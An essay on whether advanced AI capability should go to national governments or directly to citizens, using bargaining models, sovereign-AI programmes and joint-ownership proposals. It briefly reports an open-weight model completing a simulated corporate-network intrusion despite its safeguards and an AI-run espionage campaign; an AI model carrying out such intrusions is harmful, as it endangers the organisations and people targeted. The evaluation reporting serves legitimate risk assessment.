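# Giving Advanced AI to National Governments or Directly to Individual Citizens

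## What is being handed out, to whom, and what bargaining power means

Advanced AI capability is the practical ability to have the strongest AI systems do work. It depends on trained models, the computing power that runs them, and permission to use both. In the state channel, a national government receives this capability and decides how to use it or pass it on. In the individual channel, a person receives the capability and directs it, with no government in between. Some arrangements mix the two. A chatbot subscription that a government buys for every resident is state-provided AI, because the government holds the contract even though residents use the chatbot. Several governments may also build or own AI jointly. Such a multilateral scheme belongs to the state channel as long as governments decide what happens to the AI.

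The choice between giving advanced AI to governments and giving it directly to citizens involves cost, safety and national security, but also which option better preserves individuals' bargaining power against their own government. Bargaining power is citizens' ability to get the terms they want, such as lower taxes, decent schools, fair courts and freedom to criticise, because their government would lose something if they refused to cooperate. Whether an AI system adds to that power depends a good deal on exactly what the recipient holds.

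### Four forms of AI capability

With hosted access, the most familiar form, the model runs on the provider's machines and users send it requests over the internet. They can use it for almost any task the provider allows and build products with it, but they cannot keep it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the most capable models, lists what the host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, change the safeguards, revoke a user's access or discontinue the model. A host can also disrupt users' work without meaning to. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own hardware, one member complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their workflows.

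An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the many numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with enough hardware can run it privately and offline, retrain it for a new purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it for cheaper machines and share copies. The developer has no control over the model once it has been downloaded, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible.

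The forum members gave privacy, offline use, stability and cost as reasons for running models at home. One estimated that processing eight billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted provider, though the $20 excludes the price of the hardware. They also said that open models generally lagged behind proprietary ones in overall capability. The gap has narrowed considerably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, but a citizen who insists on holding the weights may still have to accept a weaker model.

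Weights also give the holder only one version of a model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which concerns organisations that want control over their own AI, points out that nothing obliges a developer to publish the next version on the same terms. The holder can keep using the old model and train it further, but rebuilding it with different data or a different design requires the original data and training recipes, which the developer may never have released. A government might pay to recreate them, but hardly any individual could afford to.

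Training a model, or running one from its weights, requires compute, meaning chips and electricity. A person with a good home computer can run a smaller open-weight model for personal use. A government with a large data centre can run thousands of copies at once, and with enough chips, data and skilled staff it can train its own model. A recipient that rents machines has less control than one that owns them, because the provider can cut off access, much as the host of a model can.

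The last form is a finished personal agent, which acts for one person, for example by searching, negotiating, filing claims or paying. Its builder has already connected a model to the tools it needs, such as a browser or a payment account. This form requires the least skill, because the user only has to state a goal. But an agent is no more secure than the model it runs on. A company can monitor or withdraw a model that runs on its servers, but not one that runs from downloaded weights on the user's own machine.

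### Why governments have needed their people

Rulers have always had technology, but they have also needed people to operate it and pay for it. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an OpenAI blog essay that gives only his own views, Ball (2026) describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining among the wealthy, the politically powerful and the people. The state needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and taxpayers willing to fund them. Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that rulers have "nothing to support them" but opinion.

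*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the same dependence more fully. States have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection and public order depend mostly on voluntary compliance, because constant coercion would take too many resources. Officials apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers can refuse to fire. Autocrats also depend on their citizens, since they must at least staff their security forces and worry about coups and uprisings.

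A government needs tax receipts and clerks every working day, which gives citizens leverage beyond the vote. Elections come only every few years and offer a choice among a handful of candidates. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the implicit pressure from this dependence may matter more than elections, and both they and Ball fear that AI could remove it.

Dependence alone has never been enough to make states treat people well, however. Many states relied heavily on serfs and conscripts and still mistreated them. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) offer an explanation in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, using a simple game. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps by imposing a new tax or removing a right. She can accept the loss, protest at some cost to herself, or "exit", which includes emigrating, moving her savings, working less or voting for someone else.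 If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then chooses whether to exit or accept the loss.

We can solve such a game by working backward from the last move. A citizen with nothing better to go to will stay, and a government that knows this will ignore her. If she would really leave, the government will respond only if it values her continued loyalty at more than the 1 it took. So the government gives way only when it depends on her and she has a credible exit. The serf has no credible exit. A wealthy resident may be free to leave, but threatening to do so wins no concession if the government can do without his money. Repression raises the cost of protest, and if that cost is high enough, even a citizen the government needs will leave without protesting.

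The main illustration of the theory is East Germany. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the population seemed loyal and the regime seemed able to ignore it. In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin until the ruling party opened the Wall. According to the theory, the regime had needed its people all along but could ignore them while they couldn't leave. Moscow's unwillingness to send troops that year surely mattered too, so the case fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

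In a longer version of the game, the government moves first and does not take the benefit from a citizen it needs who could leave. This kind of leverage therefore leaves little evidence when it works. A country's citizens could lose much of it without any visible event, and discover the loss only when the government took something from them.

### A simple bargaining model

The two conditions in that game, how much the government needs its citizens and how well they could do without it, can be restated in terms of bargaining theory. Its central term is the fallback, which is what a party can secure if cooperation breaks down. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains it with a house sale. The owner will accept anything above £50,000 and the buyer will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a gain of £20,000 for them to share. Suppose that, if the talks collapsed,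 the owner would gain £3,000 elsewhere and the buyer £7,000. Then only the remaining £10,000 is in dispute. If both are equally patient and equally averse to risk, they will probably split it evenly, which makes the price £58,000.

The same arithmetic can illustrate a bargain between citizens and their government. Let cooperation be worth S in total, let the government's fallback be g and let the citizens' fallback be c. Each side keeps its fallback and takes half of what is left, so citizens receive:

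c + (S − c − g)/2

The mathematician John Nash derived this split differently. In his solution, as Mohseni (2026) explains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the parties settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so parties who can divide the total freely each gain the same amount. The economist Ariel Rubinstein later gave another justification for even division, as Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics*.

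The numbers below are an illustration and not a measurement. Nobody knows the real values, or even a good unit for them.

| Situation | S | g | c | Citizens get | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the government gains AI | 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Only citizens gain AI | 100 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Both gain AI | 100 | 70 | 25 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
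| Both gain AI, citizens more strongly | 100 | 70 | 50 | no bargain | no bargain |
| The total doubles, but mostly without citizens' help | 200 | 170 | 10 | 20 | 180 |

In the second row, citizens lose 30 points only because the government could now manage fairly well without them. They are no less productive or organised than before, their fallback is still 10, and cooperation is still worth 100. The formula simplifies to (S + c − g)/2, so citizens lose half a point for each point added to the government's fallback and gain half a point for each point added to their own.

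When both sides gain AI, citizens do better than if the government alone had it, but much worse than before. A still better fallback could not restore their old share of 50 by agreement. Cooperation produces a total of 100 and the government's fallback is 70, so an agreement is possible only if the citizens' fallback is at most 30, and at that limit they receive exactly 30. If their fallback were 50, the two fallbacks would add up to 120, more than cooperation produces, and the bargain would break down. Muthoo finds the same danger in marriage, where spouses are likely to divorce if divorce is attractive enough to both. But divorced couples can move apart, while citizens and their government still share a territory, so the citizens would get their 50 only if the government then left them alone.

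In the last row, growth has doubled the total to 200, but citizens still receive 20, as they did when only the government had AI and the total was 100. Citizens are better off than before AI only if the total and their own fallback together rise by more than the government's fallback. Here the total rose by 100 and the government's fallback by 160. If that fallback had stopped at 70, citizens would have received 70 of the doubled total. Mohseni, who models humans and AI rather than citizens and states, reaches a similar result: growth means that satisfying the weaker party takes little from the stronger one, but it gives the stronger party no reason to do so if it neither needs nor cares about the weaker one. A government that cares about its citizens, or that courts and elections still bind, may give them more than the formula does.

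### Limits of the model

The even split suits some kinds of fallback better than others. Muthoo separates what a party gets while a dispute lasts from what it gets by walking away for good. An option to walk away changes nothing unless it beats the deal already on offer. If every fallback in the table were of this kind, each side would start from 50, and the citizens' new fallback of 50 would leave them at 50, whereas the formula gives them 70. A government fallback of 70 would leave them with 30 instead of 20. Emigration is a way of walking away, while strikes, late tax payments and grudging obedience are disputes within a continuing relationship. Most dealings between citizens and governments look more like these disputes, which is some reason to prefer the formula. A modest improvement in people's ability to leave may still gain them less than the table implies.

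Coercion is a more serious omission, because it can push c down. In bargaining theory, a side's fallback depends on what the other side can do to it as well as what it could manage alone. So, as Mohseni stresses, a weaker party can end up worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose the government's fallback is 10 and it can credibly threaten arrests and confiscation that would lower the citizens' fallback from 10 to −20. The citizens' share then drops from 50 to 35, even if the government never carries out the threat. Citizens can also threaten the government. If its fallback is 70 and they could lower it to 40 by disrupting what it runs, their share rises from 20 to 35. But the same disruption matters less when the stronger side produces more, so citizens would have to keep increasing it to maintain their bargaining position.

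The model also treats citizens as a single party, but a government that needs soldiers rarely needs any particular soldier. Mohseni shows that if the stronger side can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each receives only its fallback. In the first row of the table, citizens would then receive 10 instead of 50, however much the government depends on them as a whole. Leverage belongs to those who control something the government cannot get elsewhere, for example a union that holds together or a few engineers who keep the data centres running. Giving every citizen a capable personal agent would raise many citizens' fallbacks but would not make them act together.

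AI companies are a third party with interests of their own. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats people, the state, enterprises and AI itself as four separate holders of power. Nash's approach extends to more than two parties, but Rasmusen observes that no model of how several self-interested parties would actually haggle has become standard. The two-party arithmetic can still show how much a party's share depends on its AI supplier. Suppose that 40 of the 50 points in the citizens' improved fallback come from hosted access. If the company withdraws that access, on its own initiative or under government pressure, the citizens' fallback returns to 10 and their share falls from 70 to 50. A government whose fallback of 70 depends on a foreign company's servers faces the same risk.

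## The case for giving AI capability to governments

When a foreign company withdraws a hosted model, ministries and private citizens both lose access, but a ministry has more ways to respond. It can buy its own machines, bargain with other governments or change the law, while a citizen can only look for another supplier. Advocates of giving AI to governments therefore argue that citizens keep more control over advanced AI if a government they elect holds it for them than if each of them rents it alone.

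### What a government can do for its citizens

Some useful AI systems cost little per person but far more than any one person would pay. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million dollars. In a country of 550,000 people, a $5 million model would cost about $9 per person. Everyone who speaks the language would benefit whether or not they paid, so few would contribute voluntarily. A large AI company has little reason to serve so small a market, but a government can pay for the model through taxes.

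In poor countries, the argument for giving AI to governments is that many people lack the infrastructure to use it themselves. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 Centre for the Governance of AI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues. One study it cites found that 47 per cent of urban residents in sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents. In January 2025, a $20-a-month chatbot subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Free personal accounts would remove that cost, but most villages could not use them until someone built the networks and power lines.

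A government can also shield its citizens from foreign states and large firms by negotiating terms that no individual customer could obtain. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and all fifty top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. After a US export order in June 2026 led the American company Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide, Woodward and Rogoyski urged other governments to negotiate guarantees like those they already seek for energy and weapons: published criteria for any cut-off, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for those harmed.

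Open-weight models offer some protection without a treaty, but the strongest are too large to run at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A citizen may be free to download the model but would need the computing resources of a government or a company with a data centre to use it.

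Another argument is that governments could limit misuse. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated corporate network to break into, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts, with their safeguards switched off for the test. A public body that hosts such a model could test it first and monitor how people use it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify the work running on shared machines to detect dangerous projects. This argument assumes that the government will not misuse AI itself, but Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the first publicly reported espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work.

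The argument most relevant to citizens' bargaining power is that elections and courts restrain governments. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They argue that if AGI improved itself quickly enough, whoever built it first might in effect become a world government. They consider companies poorly suited to that role because corporate boards weren't designed to govern political power and the AI might end up serving the chief executive or a few large shareholders, whereas democratic government is at least the best system people have tried.

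MacAskill and Hadshar prefer several democracies to one. They suppose a 20 per cent chance that any given democratic leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the four leaders' intentions are independent. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a war or panic that made all four willing at once, the risk would be at least 5 per cent, about thirty times higher. A reader of their work, commenting online as damc4, objected that nobody has tested democratic government when the people in office could seize so much power so quickly.

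Voters may not always resist, either. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the prospect of a world government makes a democratic coalition more desirable than it would otherwise be, leaving other considerations aside. Their argument still shows how heavily giving AI to governments relies on elections and courts. In the bargaining model, when only the government gained AI, it cut its citizens' share from 50 to 20 because it needed them less. Holding AI on citizens' behalf does not reverse that loss. Elections and courts would have to make the government give citizens terms that it no longer had to offer in exchange for their cooperation.

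### Sovereign AI, layer by layer

Governments usually pursue AI capability under the name "sovereign AI", which means state control over some or all of the data, compute, models and rules on which a country's AI depends. Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that a country can have a different degree of control over each of these.

The data layer covers the information used to train and operate AI. A law may require companies to keep residents' records on servers inside the country, but a foreign firm can still manage those servers, so full control of the data also requires control of the systems that store and process it. Compute is harder to control. American firms design most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, so a national data centre usually depends on foreign suppliers. At the model layer, a state may train its own model but gradually lose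 control of it, because the model needs updates and connections to outside services. The last layer, which Singh and Sengupta call normative alignment, concerns whether the AI reflects local languages, values and priorities.

They turn these layers into a planning model that gives each layer a score between 0 and 1. For data, compute and rules, the score is 1 − e^(−ax), where x is spending and a measures how much each unit of money achieves. If a is 1, the first unit of spending raises the score from 0 to 0.63 and the second raises it only to 0.86. The model layer follows the same curve but gains a bonus, θDC, where D is the data score, C is the compute score and θ measures how much each helps the other. Plentiful data therefore helps little if a country lacks the machines to train on it. If θ is 0.5, a country with a data score of 0.8 and a compute score of 0.1 gets a bonus of only 0.04,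 but raising its compute score to 0.8 increases the bonus to 0.32.

The planner then combines the four scores into a sovereignty index, using weights it chooses, and decides how open to be to foreign models, clouds and research. Each further step towards openness brings less benefit than the last but adds the same exposure to foreign pressure. The best level is where the added benefit equals the added risk. For most countries this lies between isolation and complete openness, which is why Singh and Sengupta recommend "managed interdependence".

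Singh and Sengupta ask whose values a sovereign system would carry and with what democratic legitimacy, but no term in their formula measures citizens' power over the planner. The index measures a state's independence from outsiders, so a government could score 1 on every layer even if its people had no way to inspect or challenge its use of AI.

Three national programmes show how much the results vary.

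- **United Arab Emirates.** The country has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the open-weight Falcon models and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and the chips are still American.
- **India.** The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.14 billion, less than a hundredth of the Emirati figure. It supports public computing and models for Indian languages, such as those of the company Sarvam, which schools and health services use. India still relies on foreign chips and capital, and the Emirates financed a supercomputer established there in 2026.
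- **United Kingdom.** The government has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second) within a year of the plan's publication in January 2025. In April 2026 it also launched a £500 million programme to back British AI firms. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster that trains one of the world's leading models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

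All three programmes build capability that the state or its chosen firms direct, whereas South Korea and Malta also have schemes that give residents direct access to AI. An Indian patient may get better care because a clinic uses Sarvam's model, and a British researcher may be granted computing time on Isambard-AI. Both benefit, but neither can take what they gain elsewhere if the government changes its policy.

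### What a government can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski find that almost no government can afford independence in the most capable AI models. They cite estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. Even at the slower rate, such a run would cost about fourteen times as much in three years. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A government would also have to compete with the leading companies for researchers. Some of these prices come from a consultancy, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that all the cost figures are uncertain.

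Matching last year's models is much easier than matching the newest ones. Better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, and with no change in chip prices, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $44 million three years later. A determined state can therefore keep matching the leaders' older models. An older model may be good enough to translate forms and sort hospital records, but it may not detect an attack by a newer one.

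What most states can achieve is control over how they run and deploy models that others have trained. Woodward and Rogoyski divide this into four parts:

| Form of control | What the state obtains | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic machines that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Authority over important data and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
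| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests, and staff who can adapt and operate the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Under one proposal, governments would store AI model weights themselves, keep enough machines to run the models, and regularly practise switching to them from foreign services. If a foreign provider suddenly withdrew its service, the country would then have weaker AI instead of none.

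Each item in the table protects the country against outsiders, but its effect on citizens depends on how the government uses it. Domestic machines could keep citizens' services running when a foreign provider withdraws, but if officials decide who may use them, the government could cut citizens off instead. An audit law could let courts examine how a tax office's AI reaches its decisions, or it could let a ministry search the records of a company that serves its critics. Spending the money on machines that universities, newspapers and local councils control independently would protect citizens better from the ministry without weakening the country's protection against outsiders.

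### Sovereignty as a product

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that have responded to governments' demand for AI independence by selling them "sovereign" clouds, language models and data centres. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sells more chips when governments believe that independence requires a national data centre. A 2024 presentation to its investors included a world map of the sovereign AI projects in which it was involved.

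The objection is that buyers may be sovereign in name while the seller keeps much of the control. Yew and colleagues compare these contracts with the concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights to land in formally sovereign Middle Eastern countries in the twentieth century. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell one. But AI suppliers may also extract data and other resources, and they can influence what their customers understand sovereignty to mean.

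The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a *Sovereign AI Index* in April 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it found that about 70 per cent of the projects it tracked involved at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. The Emirates and Japan accounted for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments had disclosed. The index concluded that countries that build data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up relying on other American technology.

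Defenders can reply that partial control is still worth having. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity, point out that no country is fully independent: the United States needs foreign minerals, and China needs American semiconductor technology. If a supplier withdrew, a state that owns its chips and has stored the weights could carry on for years, while one that rents a "sovereign cloud" from the same foreign firm it used before might lose access the next day. The objection about sales terms is therefore strong against rented services but much weaker against owned chips and stored weights.

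Another worry, which this reply does not address, is that the word "sovereignty" can hide a government's control over its own people. Yew and colleagues set out four established meanings of sovereignty: controlling what crosses the border, exercising effective authority at home, keeping outsiders from interfering with that authority, and winning recognition from other states. All four describe powers of the state. An older democratic tradition places sovereignty in the people, and First Nations in Canada have claimed ownership and control of their own data against the federal government since 1998. Yew and colleagues also quote Jiang and Belli, who warn that governments may use talk of digital sovereignty to disguise tighter control. A purchase can make a state more independent of Washington while also giving it more power over its critics.

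### Sharing AI between countries

Few states can build the strongest AI alone, so many proposals would have the leading countries share it. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources used to make AI, access to finished systems, and the profits.

The resources include chips, data, skilled staff and knowledge of training methods. Several governments could pay for a common pool of computing power, much as European states pay for the CERN physics laboratory, and allocate time on it by agreed rules. The European Union is attempting something similar with its InvestAI programme, which aims to mobilise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five such sites would hold about 500,000 chips, compared with some 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single data centre of the American company SpaceXAI. A country with donated chips but no engineers, or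 with engineers but no steady electricity, gains little.

Access is simpler to share, because the recipient does not have to develop anything. Donors could subsidise hosted models for poorer countries, as the vaccine alliance Gavi subsidises vaccines, or fund open-weight models that anyone may adapt. Leading states also have strategic reasons to offer access, since it wins customers and diplomatic support, and a donor that hosts the model can threaten to withdraw access. In 2023 China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries. By 2026 producer governments were also backing export packages that combine chips, cloud services and models.

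Sharing profits gives recipients the most freedom, since they can spend money on whatever they need. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or own shares in AI companies through an international fund and distribute the dividends. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

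Benefit sharing can bypass the state. A fund could send cash directly to individuals, or a company could offer them cheap accounts. Dennis and colleagues leave open who should distribute the benefits within a country. Governments may be corrupt or partisan, but outsiders who bypass a government are making decisions about another country's resources, and its leaders will object more strongly as more money is involved. The choice of distributor also changes the bargain between citizens and their government, as a small extension of the earlier model shows.

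In the model before AI, cooperation between citizens and their government is worth 100, and each side has a fallback of 10 and receives 50. A foreign fund might then pay in 20 points a year whether or not the two sides cooperate. If the government receives the money, the total rises to 120 and the government's fallback to 30, so citizens get (120 + 10 − 30)/2, which is still 50. If citizens receive it, their fallback rises instead and they get (120 + 30 − 10)/2, or 70. In this model, the party that receives the payment keeps all of it. A generous government might spend its 20 points on schools, but it would not have to do so to win its citizens' cooperation.

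### The Intelsat model

Under a more ambitious multilateral scheme, governments would jointly own the most powerful AI. The most detailed version copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received the service, a share of the earnings, access to the inventions and the right to own their ground stations.

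Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, so no decision could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

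The United States could have built the satellites alone. It shared them partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because a worldwide network needed ground stations in other countries. Forethought's history fits the bargaining model rather well, because the allies had something the United States needed even though they had no satellites of their own.

For AI, the allies' main asset is the supply of chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of chip production. Ownership would be divided as follows:

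| Holder | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Available for other countries, companies and individuals to buy | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to ownership, but companies and individuals would have no vote. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

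The second requirement, the need for five other founders, matters because the United States could otherwise win votes by itself if companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent. Only 77 points would then carry votes, and the American 52 would make up 67.5 per cent of them, just over the two-thirds needed. The proposal also includes physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

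Forethought compares this plan with three alternatives and tentatively prefers it, while describing the proposal as work in progress:

| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Less risk that one country's leader becomes a dictator; more legitimacy; more sharing; perhaps a longer lead over rivals | Slower decisions; more people who could leak secrets |
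| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; less chance of including China |

The project is most troubling for citizens when compared with private companies. Its members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, so that it could slow down without being overtaken. The ban might well reduce the danger of an arms race, but it would also leave people everywhere with one source of the strongest AI, controlled by governments. With several competing companies, a dissident who lost one account could open another elsewhere, unless the government had pressured all the suppliers. Under a monopoly, her access would depend on rules that her own government might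 have helped to write.

### Equal states and unequal people

Any shared scheme needs a rule for dividing the benefits. Giving each country the same amount sounds fair, but countries differ enormously in size. Malta has about 550,000 people and India about 1.45 billion. Suppose a fund distributes $10 billion a year among 200 countries with 8 billion people between them. The results under three rules, in round figures, are:

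| Rule | Malta receives | Per person in Malta | India receives | Per person in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per country | $50 million | $91 | $50 million | 3 cents |
| Equal amount per person | $0.7 million | $1.25 | $1.8 billion | $1.25 |
| Half by each rule | $25 million | $46 | $931 million | 64 cents |

If every country received an equal share, a Maltese resident's portion would be more than 2,600 times an Indian's. Forethought proposes reserving 10 per cent of ownership for countries in good standing and splitting it half equally by country and half by population. Under that rule, a Maltese resident's portion would still be about 70 times as large as an Indian's.

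Voting raises the same problem. MacAskill and Hadshar reject one vote per country because it would give people in many small states at least a hundred times the voting power of Americans. They also reject one vote per person because they fear a country could use advanced technology to multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and so take control. They favour fixed voting weights, though they admit these could become badly unfair as populations change.

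Equal treatment of states still has some merit. A small country has little to bargain with, and a minimum share protects it from larger neighbours. A fixed cost such as a testing institute may also be nearly as high for Malta as for a much bigger country. These reasons support a modest minimum share for each country, but they hardly justify a ratio of thousands to one.

Even the rule that allots $1.25 per person would pay $1.8 billion to the Indian government and nothing directly to Indian citizens. "Per person" describes how the fund calculates a country's share. It doesn't determine what a particular citizen receives unless the scheme pays people directly or gives them a legal claim on the money.

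### What binds a member government at home

The terms that Forethought describes for the original Intelsat concern capital, votes, contracts and technical information, not how members treated their citizens. Intelsat had little reason to regulate that in 1964, but the omission would be serious in a scheme for sharing AI, because an AI that can read every message gives a government far more power over its people than a satellite that carries telephone calls.

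Benefit-sharing proposals attach conditions mostly to protect other countries or serve the donor. Dennis and colleagues discuss tying benefits to safety standards and cooperation on export controls. They also warn that AI may help states carry out intrusive surveillance, which gives donors a reason to consider how a recipient treats its people. The conditions on current offers are similarly limited. The Emirates, for example, had to accept American rules on exports and on cooperation with China. China is unlikely to set conditions that protect dissidents, because its approach to AI governance prioritizes national sovereignty and social stability. The European Union offers more protection because its AI Act forbids certain uses, such as manipulating people, but the Act is a general law and not part of the terms on which member states share computing power.

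The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal mentions persecution in one line. It promises non-members in good standing a commitment not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty "or to persecute people on its own soil". It is unclear whose soil this means. Members' obligations, which the draft lists separately, concern money, limits on training and compliance with the project's other agreements. A non-member keeps its good standing if it trains no very large models without permission and does not attack member countries, so it could use AI to help jail its critics without losing that standing. The draft provides no court or complaints procedure for individuals, and enforcement is a major decision left to the member governments.

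The founders are all democracies, whose courts and voters might stop some abuses. But the proposal invites other countries, including China, to join, and excluding a country would take a two-thirds vote.

The AI itself might provide a stronger safeguard. The member governments would set limits on the principles that guide the project's models, and Forethought suggests limits that prevent an AI from being loyal to any single country or person. These limits could also require the AI to refuse when an official asks it to track journalists or fake evidence against an opponent. This would bind a government more directly than a treaty clause, because officials could not use the project's AI for persecution at all. But the member governments would have to approve a rule that restrains them, and a large enough majority could later remove it.

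## The case for giving AI capability directly to individuals

If governments can vote to remove a safeguard, citizens depend on them not to do so. Advocates of giving AI directly to individuals want people to have AI of their own in case governments do remove it. They accept that elections and courts restrain governments, but argue that these have worked partly because governments also needed their people. They expect AI to end that need.

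### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), gives the fullest version of this argument, starting with companies. A laptop made an analyst more productive but couldn't do the analyst's job, so companies bought laptops and kept their analysts. Drago and Laine then consider an AI system that does any junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Most companies would first stop hiring juniors, then lay people off after a bad quarter, and do the same to managers as the systems improved. Companies that held back would lose business to those that didn't. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and high prices to slow this down in places, and they call the final stage, a company with no human staff, speculative.

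Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine argue that governments treat people well partly because they need them, and they say the same of large companies. Automation removes that need. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies gains little by educating workers whom nobody will hire. If the state has no reason to fund schools, teaching jobs won't be safe even if parents always prefer human teachers.

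Drago and Laine compare such a government to oil states that neglect their people, and suggest watching tax receipts for early signs of the curse. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A steep rise in that share as income taxes shrank would suggest that the curse had begun.

Finally, Drago and Laine argue that citizens can vote a leader out because the leader cannot have an economy or an army without them. If AI runs the factories and flies the drones, a leader who ignores an election result does not have to fear a strike or a mutiny. Surveillance could also expose most organised opposition before it became dangerous. In the bargaining model, this is the case where only the government gains AI.

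Votes could still give citizens power after wages disappear. A government that no longer needs taxpayers still faces the next election, and voters who have lost their jobs have every reason to demand a share of AI profits. Drago and Laine largely accept this. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and they cite Norway, which was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Their argument is best read as a claim that elections alone would have to keep governments responsive to citizens, without the help of governments' economic dependence on them. They add that if a state taxed AI companies heavily to support its people, it might fall behind rivals that did not.

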